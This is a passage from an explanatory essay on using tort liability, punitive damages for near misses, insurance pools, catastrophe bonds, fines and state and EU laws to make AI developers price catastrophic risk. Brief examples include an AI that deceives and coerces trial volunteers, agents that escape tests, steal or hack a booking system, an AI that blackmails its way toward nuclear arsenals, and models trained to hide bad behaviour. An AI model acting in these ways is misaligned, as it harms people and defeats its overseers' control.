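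Lenders can write safety conditions into a loan, but if they can't check whether the developer meets them, they will charge more interest to cover the risk. Like an insurance premium, the extra interest leaves the developer with less to lose. Shavell also cites research suggesting that parties who might have to pay for someone else's accidents may reduce their own capital to avoid paying. A milder option would be to rank accident victims ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy. If the developer caused a disaster, the lender could then lose its loan, but no more.

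### Which developers should have to insure?

Insurers could more easily supply coverage if the law made every AI company buy only a small policy, but Trout considers such a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate the worse option. Small policies bring little inspection and mostly pay for everyday product harms. They also do nothing about catastrophic losses above the policy limit, which are the losses a judgment-proof developer ignores.

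Trout prefers an insurance mandate that applies only to a few major developers, covers the catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude, and bars captive insurers. A captive can't fix a developer's inability to pay damages unless it holds money that the developer would not otherwise have had. Trout hopes the mandate would push the developers into forming a mutual insurer.

This design fits the evidence that insurers inspect more closely when they have a lot to lose. It is less suited to the judgment-proof problem. The major developers have enough at stake to worry about a $10 billion accident, while a small company that releases a dangerous open-weight model may have almost nothing to lose. A mandate that chose developers by size would miss the small company, although it might help with losses too large for even the major developers to pay.

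The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises a talk in which Weil proposed combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A start-up with a harmless chatbot would need little cover, but one whose model could help design a pathogen would need a great deal, whatever its revenue. The requirement could also apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which premiums based on sales do not account for.

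Someone would have to measure those capabilities, and a developer that could save millions by scoring low would have a reason to test its model less thoroughly. Two developers with equally capable models would also need the same amount of cover even if only one had good safeguards. Only a lower premium could then reward the safeguards, which again requires an insurer that can judge them. For open-weight models, the insurer would have to set that premium before release and cover harm that might occur years later, because the developer can't add a safeguard to copies that other people already have.

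## Punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

Even a rich, well-insured developer can't pay damages beyond its assets and insurance. Suppose a developer with $10 billion to lose runs a system that has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $1 million. A $30 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but save the developer only $500,000.

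In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds that a still worse disaster might stop the courts from working, and that extinction would leave nobody to sue. Strict liability doesn't help, because a court still can't collect after the event. Weil proposes collecting earlier, when the developer has caused a smaller accident and can still pay.

### Charging for the catastrophe at the near miss

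Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Economists also see them as a way to make companies pay for harm to victims who never win in court. If only one victim in four wins, a company pays for a quarter of the harm it does, and quadrupling what each winner receives would make it pay for all of it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) extends this idea to harms for which no victim could ever collect.

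Courts would award these damages after a near miss, an accident small enough to compensate that shares its causes with a possible catastrophe. In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Nobody wanted it to behave this way. A system with more ambitious, longer-term goals might have hidden the same disregard for instructions until it could do far more damage, and the people who released this system couldn't have been sure it wasn't that kind.

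Suppose near misses related to the $1 trillion catastrophe have a 2% chance of happening each year. To make the developer bear the $100 million of annual expected harm, each near miss must carry punitive damages of $100 million ÷ 0.02, or $5 billion. This is a two-hundredth of $1 trillion, because there are 200 near misses for every catastrophe. A safeguard that halved the chance of both would now save the developer $50 million a year in punitive damages, so the developer would pay $30 million for it.

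A lawsuit may involve many plaintiffs and several kinds of accident, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that could never be compensated, here $100 million. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. If the near miss does $100 million of damage, C_T is 2% of that, or $2 million. The first two terms then give $5 billion for all the plaintiffs together.

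The last term measures how much precautions against this accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. E_P is an elasticity. It equals 1 if measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. The table splits the 2% yearly risk between two kinds of accident, each with a 1% chance of doing $100 million of damage.

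| Near miss | Elasticity | Punitive damages if it happens | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and steals from other companies | 1 | $8.3 billion | $83 million |
| An agent deletes a hospital's records by mistake | 0.2 | $1.7 billion | $17 million |

The total is still $100 million a year, but most of it now falls on the accident whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe.

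The jury has to base C_T on the harm expected when the developer released the system, so it must also estimate how likely the near miss was. Weil suggests that a jury could instead add up the harm the system has actually done, since its developer would withdraw it after the near miss. C_T would then be $100 million instead of $2 million, the award would shrink to $100 million, and a developer that paid it one year in fifty would expect to pay $2 million a year for a $100 million risk.

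### Would the Constitution allow 50 to 1?

Weil wants punitive damages to be available even against careful developers, but under state law, courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Weil doubts that judges will drop this requirement. State legislatures could drop it, but they can't change the federal Constitution's Due Process Clause, which the Supreme Court has used to limit punitive awards.

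In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a dealer had sold a repainted car as new. The repainting reduced the car's value by $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded the buyer $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found this ratio of 500 to 1 grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what fines the law set for similar conduct. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had treated a Utah couple in bad faith. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and warned that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. It added that a ratio of 1 to 1 might be the limit when the compensation is already substantial.

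The near miss in the example did $100 million of damage, so $5 billion is a ratio of 50 to 1. The table shows how the limits in *State Farm* would affect the incentive, assuming as before that the safeguard halves the chance of the near miss and of the catastrophe.

| Highest ratio allowed | Punitive award | Expected cost per year | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
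| 9 to 1 | $900 million | $18 million | $9 million |
| 1 to 1 | $100 million | $2 million | $1 million |

At either of the lower ratios, the developer does not adopt the $30 million safeguard. The award also no longer depends on the size of the catastrophe, so the developer gains nothing from a precaution that reduces only the risk of catastrophe.

These ratios are not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), an oil company had tried to reduce the royalties it owed by making a groundless claim. The Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions. The case is the best precedent for Weil's proposal because the Court compared the award with harm that never happened.

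*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes the precedent much less useful. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may consider the danger to other people when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* was "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". Nearly all of Weil's N is harm to strangers. (The widow kept her award in the end. Oregon's highest court upheld it again, and in 2009 the Supreme Court left that decision alone, although the ratio was about 97 to 1.)

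Weil argues that a statute announcing the rule in advance would give developers the fair notice that due process requires. That argument works well against *Gore*, which relied heavily on notice, but less well against *Philip Morris*, where the Court objected to punishing a company for harming people who were not parties to the case. Defenders of the statute could reply that the award charges the developer for a risk it took, not for injuries to strangers, and that the developer can contest the size of the risk at trial. No court has ruled on that distinction. If courts rejected it, the state could collect the money as a fine, which would be subject to a different constitutional test.

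### Can a jury estimate a 0.01% risk?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the constitutional problem and adds that accidents correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find and that courts would improvise widely varying estimates of the correlation. In Trout's view, developers would get only a weak, noisy signal about what to fix, and might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

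Weil expects both sides to call experts who would rely on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would attempt it. If these were 10% and 0.1%, their product would be the 0.01% in the example. The tests cover only the routes that somebody has thought of, so the total across routes is a minimum. The jury must also assess the risk from the developer's position at the time of release. It may treat the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but not as proof that the danger was always obvious.

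The first estimate seems feasible, but the second is much harder. If a system does something catastrophic once in a thousand opportunities, and testers can't safely recreate those opportunities, no practical number of tests would reveal that rate. A tenfold error would change a $5 billion award to $500 million or $50 billion.

Weil replies that individual juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. This works only if the developer can afford the largest awards. If three juries in four awarded nothing and the fourth awarded $20 billion, the average award would be $5 billion, but a developer with only $10 billion would expect to pay $2.5 billion. Trout's remark about lawyers also has merit. After a near miss, a legal team that halves the chance of a $5 billion award is worth up to $2.5 billion,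 and a developer that expects to hire such a team has less to fear from punitive damages even before a near miss happens.

Weil's other reply, also used to defend strict liability, is that regulators would have to estimate the same risks before anything had gone wrong, and decide what developers should do about them. This is a fair point against detailed safety rules. It is less convincing against Trout's alternative, a government fee set in advance from experts' estimates of the risk, because the fee and the award both depend on an estimate of the same probability.

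### Catastrophes without warnings, and warnings that disappear

The number of near misses limits how large a catastrophe the method can cover. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten, only up to ten times that loss. In the podcast, Weil puts the largest existing insurance policies at about $10 billion. At that limit, covering a $1 trillion catastrophe would require at least 100 near misses per catastrophe, and the invented case has 200.

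Nobody knows the real ratio. It is probably highest for clumsy misuse, such as a home-made pathogen that sickens a few people but doesn't spread, because most such attempts would fail. It could be very low for a capable AI system that waits until it is confident of success, the case that worries many safety researchers most. Weil concedes that the method does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. The near misses have to be likely, but they don't have to occur, since a developer that expects to pay for them will try to prevent them. The developer also doesn't have to bear the entire risk, since the $30 million safeguard would be worth buying if punitive damages made it bear a little over 60%.

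Punitive damages for a near miss also require a victim. A LessWrong post about *Foom Liability*, an earlier version of the idea, describes an AI that hacks and blackmails its way to apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before its operators shut it down, without clearly harming any innocent person. Such an accident would be extremely alarming, but without an injury there might be no lawsuit in which to award the damages.

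Developers might also prevent near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil designed the formula to discourage this, but it does so only while the developer can pay the full award. If the developer in the example halves the chance of a near miss to 1% and the risk of catastrophe stays the same, the award should double to $10 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $100 million a year. If it cuts the chance to 0.5%, the award should be $20 billion, but it can pay only half of that, so its expected cost falls to $50 million a year. If it eliminates near misses altogether, it pays nothing, even though the catastrophe is just as likely.

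Hiding near misses would cost a developer less than preventing them. The developer could compensate the victims generously in return for silence, or train a model in ways that teach it to conceal bad behaviour. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would avoid giving a few plaintiffs billions of dollars, but it would also make a private settlement more attractive, because the two sides could share what the fund would have received.

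For the worst harms, the award itself becomes too large to pay. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when weighing the costs of safety rules. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is $80 billion of expected harm, even without counting future generations. If related near misses had a 2% probability, the damages for each would have to be $4 trillion, nearly five times OpenAI's reported value in May 2026. Under existing law, by contrast, wrongful-death damages in almost every state exclude the value of life to the person who died, so, as Weil notes, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would strictly be zero. Weil wants legislatures to correct this.

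Weil proposes compulsory insurance alongside punitive damages, which would raise the amount a developer could pay. But California and New York generally forbid insurers to pay their customers' punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. The two policies would work together in those states only if the legislature made an exception.

### Hanson's foom liability

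The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler version before Weil. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it escapes control. Hanson's *Foom Liability* observes that this scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. Developers would be strictly liable for those cases and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

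D = (M + H) × Fⁿ,

where H is the harm to the victims, M a fixed minimum, F a number greater than 1, and n the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The eight are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

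Hanson doesn't set values for M and F. If M is $1 million, a clinical-trial accident that did $100 million of damage and showed four of the signs would cost the developer $1.6 billion if F is 2 and $8.2 billion if F is 3. A jury wouldn't have to estimate any probabilities, but somebody would have to choose F, and the formula doesn't tie that choice to the size of the risk. Weil objects that the signs don't deserve equal weight and that many of them are matters of degree. The list is also out of date, since acting as an agent now contributes to almost any accident that an AI agent causes.

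The fixed minimum in Hanson's formula is an advantage when the harm is small. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an agent in Australia that allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get its user into a full class, and bumped someone else out. The victim's loss was trivial, and Weil's formula shares out punitive damages largely in proportion to the injury, so the incident would draw little of them if larger near misses were also likely. Under Hanson's formula, it would cost $4 million if M were $1 million, F were 2 and two of the signs were present.

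### What Weil changed, and what legislators took up

Weil still defends the proposal but now relies on it less. A February 2026 talk hosted by the Berkman Klein Center included punitive damages for uninsurable risks. In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, Weil called for a regulator that would set insurance requirements and could ask a court to block a model if near misses were too rare or the danger too great for damages to cover. One example was a system with a 5% chance of causing extinction. Weil also expected that creating such a regulator would be very difficult politically.

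The bills that Weil helped write do not include punitive damages. Legislators in New York and Rhode Island introduced the first in 2025. A later Rhode Island bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or was careless. A developer would avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Under this bill, the patients in Weil's clinical trial could probably recover their losses, but not damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

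The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, addresses catastrophes directly but imposes liability only after they happen. Strict liability begins at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Weil criticised Anthropic in 2024 for proposing to a California senator that developers should be liable only after a catastrophe, and the same criticism applies to the model bill. The developer with $10 billion to lose would still count the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe as a cost of $1 million a year.

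## Industry pools and government backstops

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could cost more than any of them owned and more than insurers would cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe its two aims as securing money for victims and removing an obstacle to private investment. The Act splits the cost of an accident into layers paid by different parties, and several proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from it.

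### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The table gives the current amounts for large American reactors, taken from *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies |
| Retrospective payments | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | Every reactor operator, after the accident |
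| Surcharge, if claims may exceed the first two amounts | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million | Every reactor operator |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Not fixed | Congress decides whether to provide more |

The law does not say where Congress would find the money, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) points out.

For the private layer, nuclear operators must buy as much cover as insurers offer on reasonable terms, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Increase in Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. The requirement rose from $450 million after the insurers wrote to the NRC in 2023. A similar rule for AI would today require developers to buy only a few hundred million dollars of cover, because that is all they can find.

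If an accident at one plant did $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limits the operators' payments to $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting their share would take just over four years. Operators must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence.

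The company that caused the accident pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else, which is 1% of the damage. A safeguard that prevented $100 million of expected harm to outsiders each year would therefore save a company with one reactor only about $1 million in retrospective payments. An accident can also destroy a reactor worth billions, which gives the company a strong reason to be careful. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because its model still works after causing a disaster.

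No nuclear accident has yet triggered the retrospective payments. Three Mile Island, the worst in the United States, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, half of the $140 million then available.

### Inspections and peer pressure

American Nuclear Insurers inspects the plants it covers and can add a surcharge to the premiums of those that score badly. Trout reports that the inspection scores correlate with the regulator's findings and with a private industry safety index, which suggests they reflect real differences in safety. But the surcharge is a weak incentive. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even halving it would save the operator only about $550,000 a year. The insurers' power comes more from being the only pool that writes this cover, which operators need to keep their licences.

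Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the operators, insures damage to the plant itself. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it. As in other mutuals, the members have a reason to monitor one another, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, does most of the checking. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each plant, and NEIL considers its ratings when setting premiums.

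Serious incidents at American reactors have become much rarer since the 1970s, and Trout gives insurers a large share of the credit. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), an NRC memorandum, mainly credits the rules adopted after Three Mile Island, such as requirements for better emergency cooling and operator training. It also calls INPO's evaluations a significant factor, but says nobody can measure how much of the improvement came from the regulator, INPO or the companies. The NRC, as the regulator, has its own reasons to credit regulation, but its memorandum still supports the case for peer review better than the case for insurance premiums.

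### Did insurers predict accidents better than the government?

Trout also argues that nuclear insurers priced a rare catastrophe accurately with very little data. By this account, their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years, and a 1992 study showed that the insurers had been closer. If so, AI insurers might also be able to price rare catastrophes accurately with little data.

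The original documents provide much less support for this. The 1-in-400 figure was calculated from the premiums insurers charged in 1981, in a report for the NRC that year, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then, large reactors of the standard American type had run for 416 reactor-years with one such accident, so dividing accidents by reactor-years would have given almost the same figure. The government's estimate dates from 1975, before the accident.

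Insurers' estimates from before the accident would be a better test. The 1981 report mentions a 1973 estimate of one in 1,700, inferred from premiums by a different method. That was still far closer to the record than one in 20,000. But one accident is weak evidence of the true rate. If smaller reactors are included, the record was one accident in 517 reactor-years, which is statistically compatible with rates from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. The estimates also covered different events, since the government counted melted reactor cores and the insurers' premiums covered anything that led to a large claim.

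The 1992 study, Taylor's memorandum, does not mention the insurers' estimates and describes its own absolute figures as very uncertain. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. A rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Safer plants probably explain much of the difference. At most, the record shows that insurers were more pessimistic than the government before an accident, and that the accident partly justified their view.

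### The subsidy in the cap

Operators pay nothing for damage above about $16.3 billion, so a measure that halved the damage from a $100 billion accident would not reduce their liability.

The yearly value of this protection is the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average damage above it. If that average were $100 billion, a probability of one in 100,000 would make the subsidy $1 million per reactor, and one in 10,000 would make it $10 million. Published estimates differ even more. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at about $21.7 million per reactor per year after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) gave roughly $600,000.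 The disagreement is unlikely to end, because everyone has to extrapolate from small losses to accidents that have never happened in the United States.

*Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market think tank AIER, criticizes the arrangement and argues that the market should determine insurance and safety without government involvement. Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticized it when the available sum was far smaller. They complained that victims had "only the illusion of coverage" and wanted the utilities to set up their own compensation fund.

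A company cannot pay more than it has, even if its liability is uncapped. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the state had to finance compensation of several times $16.3 billion, with contributions from other nuclear companies. The American pool can collect more than most utilities could pay alone. Its weakness is that operators pay no fee for the risk above the cap.

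### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Large construction projects stalled because banks would not lend to uninsured borrowers.

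The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires US insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing their largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of the previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. The government charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. A landlord who makes a building safer may get a discount from a private insurer, but the government does not charge safer landlords less.

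AI insurers have begun adding exclusions before any comparable loss has occurred, which may make a sudden withdrawal less likely. Trout and colleagues still think insurers could withdraw suddenly, because so many policies cover AI without mentioning it. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers pulled out and business slowed down. A government would probably step in quickly to prevent this, and a backstop designed in a hurry is likely to be free for insurers.

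### Four proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Does a safer developer pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutual of leading developers | All the members | Every year, with possible extra payments after an accident | Only if the mutual can judge safeguards |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer pays interest, and investors bear the loss | Interest every year, the loss after an accident | Only if investors can judge safeguards |
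| Shared residual liability | The developer at fault, then its rivals | After an accident | Yes if its care prevents accidents, but not for its share of rivals' accidents |
| The state as insurer of last resort | Developers pay fees, and taxpayers bear any shortfall | Fees every year | Yes, if the fee reflects safeguards |

Suppose five developers form a mutual and share accident losses equally. Each has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident, so each expects to pay $200 million a year. If one buys a $30 million safeguard that halves its own risk, the pool saves an expected $100 million, but the buyer's share of the saving is only $20 million, so it does better to let the others pay for safety. If the mutual requires all five to buy the safeguard, each pays $30 million and saves an expected $100 million. The members therefore have good reason to vote for the rule, provided the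 mutual can check that everyone follows it.

To raise $16.3 billion after an accident, a mutual of only five companies would need almost $3.3 billion from each, about 20 times what a nuclear operator owes per reactor. An AI disaster could also frighten investors away from the whole industry just when those payments were due, so the mutual would need money or bank guarantees in advance.

A mutual run by leading developers could also write standards that protect its members from competition. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, says the big utilities control the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and have little interest in welcoming newcomers. If the law made insurance compulsory, the mutual could shut a start-up out of the market by refusing to insure it. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many federal antitrust rules but does not let them organise a boycott. The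 ban on boycotts helps a start-up the mutual refuses outright, but not one facing expensive requirements that add little safety. A regulator would have to review those requirements.

If developers don't form a mutual insurer, Trout proposes that the government require insurers to offer cover through a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactors. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

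Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds for the largest losses. Investors put money into a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already uses such bonds for earthquakes. The money is set aside before any accident, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But an earthquake bond can pay out according to the strength of the shaking, and an AI bond has no equally clear trigger. Investors also like earthquake bonds because earthquakes rarely move the stock market, whereas an AI disaster could reduce the value of their other investments. They would therefore demand more interest on an AI bond, however careful the developer was.

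**Shared residual liability.** *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, the other leading developers should pay the rest. If a developer with $2 billion to lose caused a $10 billion accident, its four rivals would owe $2 billion each. The safeguard would still save that developer only $20 million a year, but it would save its rivals $80 million together. They could insist that the developer buy the safeguard, or pay for it themselves. But they would need some way to inspect its systems, which companies guard closely, and each rival would prefer that another paid. Friedman's rule is harsher on the company at fault than Price-Anderson, because that company must pay everything it can before anyone else contributes.

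**The state as insurer.** A government can't easily convince developers that it won't rescue them, because no government would leave the victims of a catastrophe without help. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes that developers pay for this protection in advance. For the $1 trillion catastrophe in the previous section, the fee would be $100 million a year, and the $30 million safeguard would halve it. The fee works like a tax on risk. Unlike damages, it could cover extinction, because the government collects it beforehand. Trout would spend the proceeds on safety research by matching developers' contributions to the projects they choose.

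To set the fee, Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty their best strategy. But the method can't reveal knowledge that nobody has. Developers' employees would also have a financial interest in low estimates, and that interest might outweigh any reward for honesty.

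If the experts put the risk ten times too low, the fee would be $10 million, the safeguard would save only $5 million, and the developer would not buy it. If they put it ten times too high, the developer might have to shut down a useful system. Nuclear regulators could at least draw on hundreds of years of operation with similar reactors, while AI developers replace their models within months. The government could start with a low fee and publish the reasons for each developer's risk estimate, so developers could see which safeguards would lower the estimate and outsiders could challenge the figures.

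## Fines, safety rules and safe harbours

A government can fine developers for lacking a safeguard without estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which it would have to do to charge them a fee for the risk they create. It needs to know only that the safeguard is worth having and whether each developer has it. It can also impose the fine before anyone gets hurt, without the proof of injury and causation that a lawsuit needs.

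Fines are useful against developers that could not pay damages. A developer with $2 billion to lose can't pay for a $10 billion accident, but it can pay a $300 million fine.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a decision about costs and benefits. If breaking a rule saves a company s, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is p, the company obeys the rule when

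pF > s.

In the running example, leaving out the safeguard saves the developer $30 million a year. A $1.5 billion fine deters this if the yearly chance of paying it exceeds 2%. A $1 million fine is too small to deter it, because a developer certain to pay the fine every year would still save $29 million a year.

A fine can also be too large. Suppose leaving out a required safeguard does $100 million of expected harm a year, and a developer that leaves it out has a 10% chance of being fined each year. With a $1 billion fine, the developer's expected penalty is also $100 million a year. It would then leave the safeguard out only if it cost more than that, in which case society would be better off without it. A larger fine would force developers to buy safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, so heavy fines make a badly chosen rule more wasteful.

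Inspections cost a government much more than fines do, so rare inspections and very large fines seem to be the cheapest way to meet Becker's condition, although regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of its revenue and came almost three years after the inquiry began.

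Companies also have to believe that the regulator will act. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

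### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

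On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. Rules for high-risk uses such as education and biometrics will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in physical products from August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

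The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, and the Act lets the Commission fine a company that refuses. Procedural rules from July cover access to models through their programming interfaces, according to the law firm Sorainen. The office also relies on informants. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, people who work with a provider can report it anonymously, while other complainants must identify themselves. Offering insiders anonymity is sensible because a developer's own staff are the most likely to know that a safeguard is missing.

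According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market, which suggests that it had not yet taken those steps. The letter also criticises the Act because its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. If AI developers respond as the paper mills did, the Commission's requests will change little until it fines someone.

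The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce risks that stem from "development". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out arguments on both sides about models that a company uses only internally. If the exemption applies, a developer could omit a safeguard in its own laboratory without risking a fine.

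### Laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

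Schwarcz and Wolff describe this as a $1 million limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people. The limit applies only to what the state can collect for each violation, and victims can still sue for their losses.

Each developer writes its own framework under SB 53. The developer in the example pays $1 million if it promised to use the $30 million safeguard and then leaves it out, but it breaks no rule if it never made the promise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Its advantage is that anyone can compare a published promise with what the developer does. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the two sides disagreed about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in the framework. A broken promise could cost a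 developer much more in a negligence case, where victims could use it as evidence of carelessness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have broken it yet. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows SB 53, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties of $10 million and $30 million and prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

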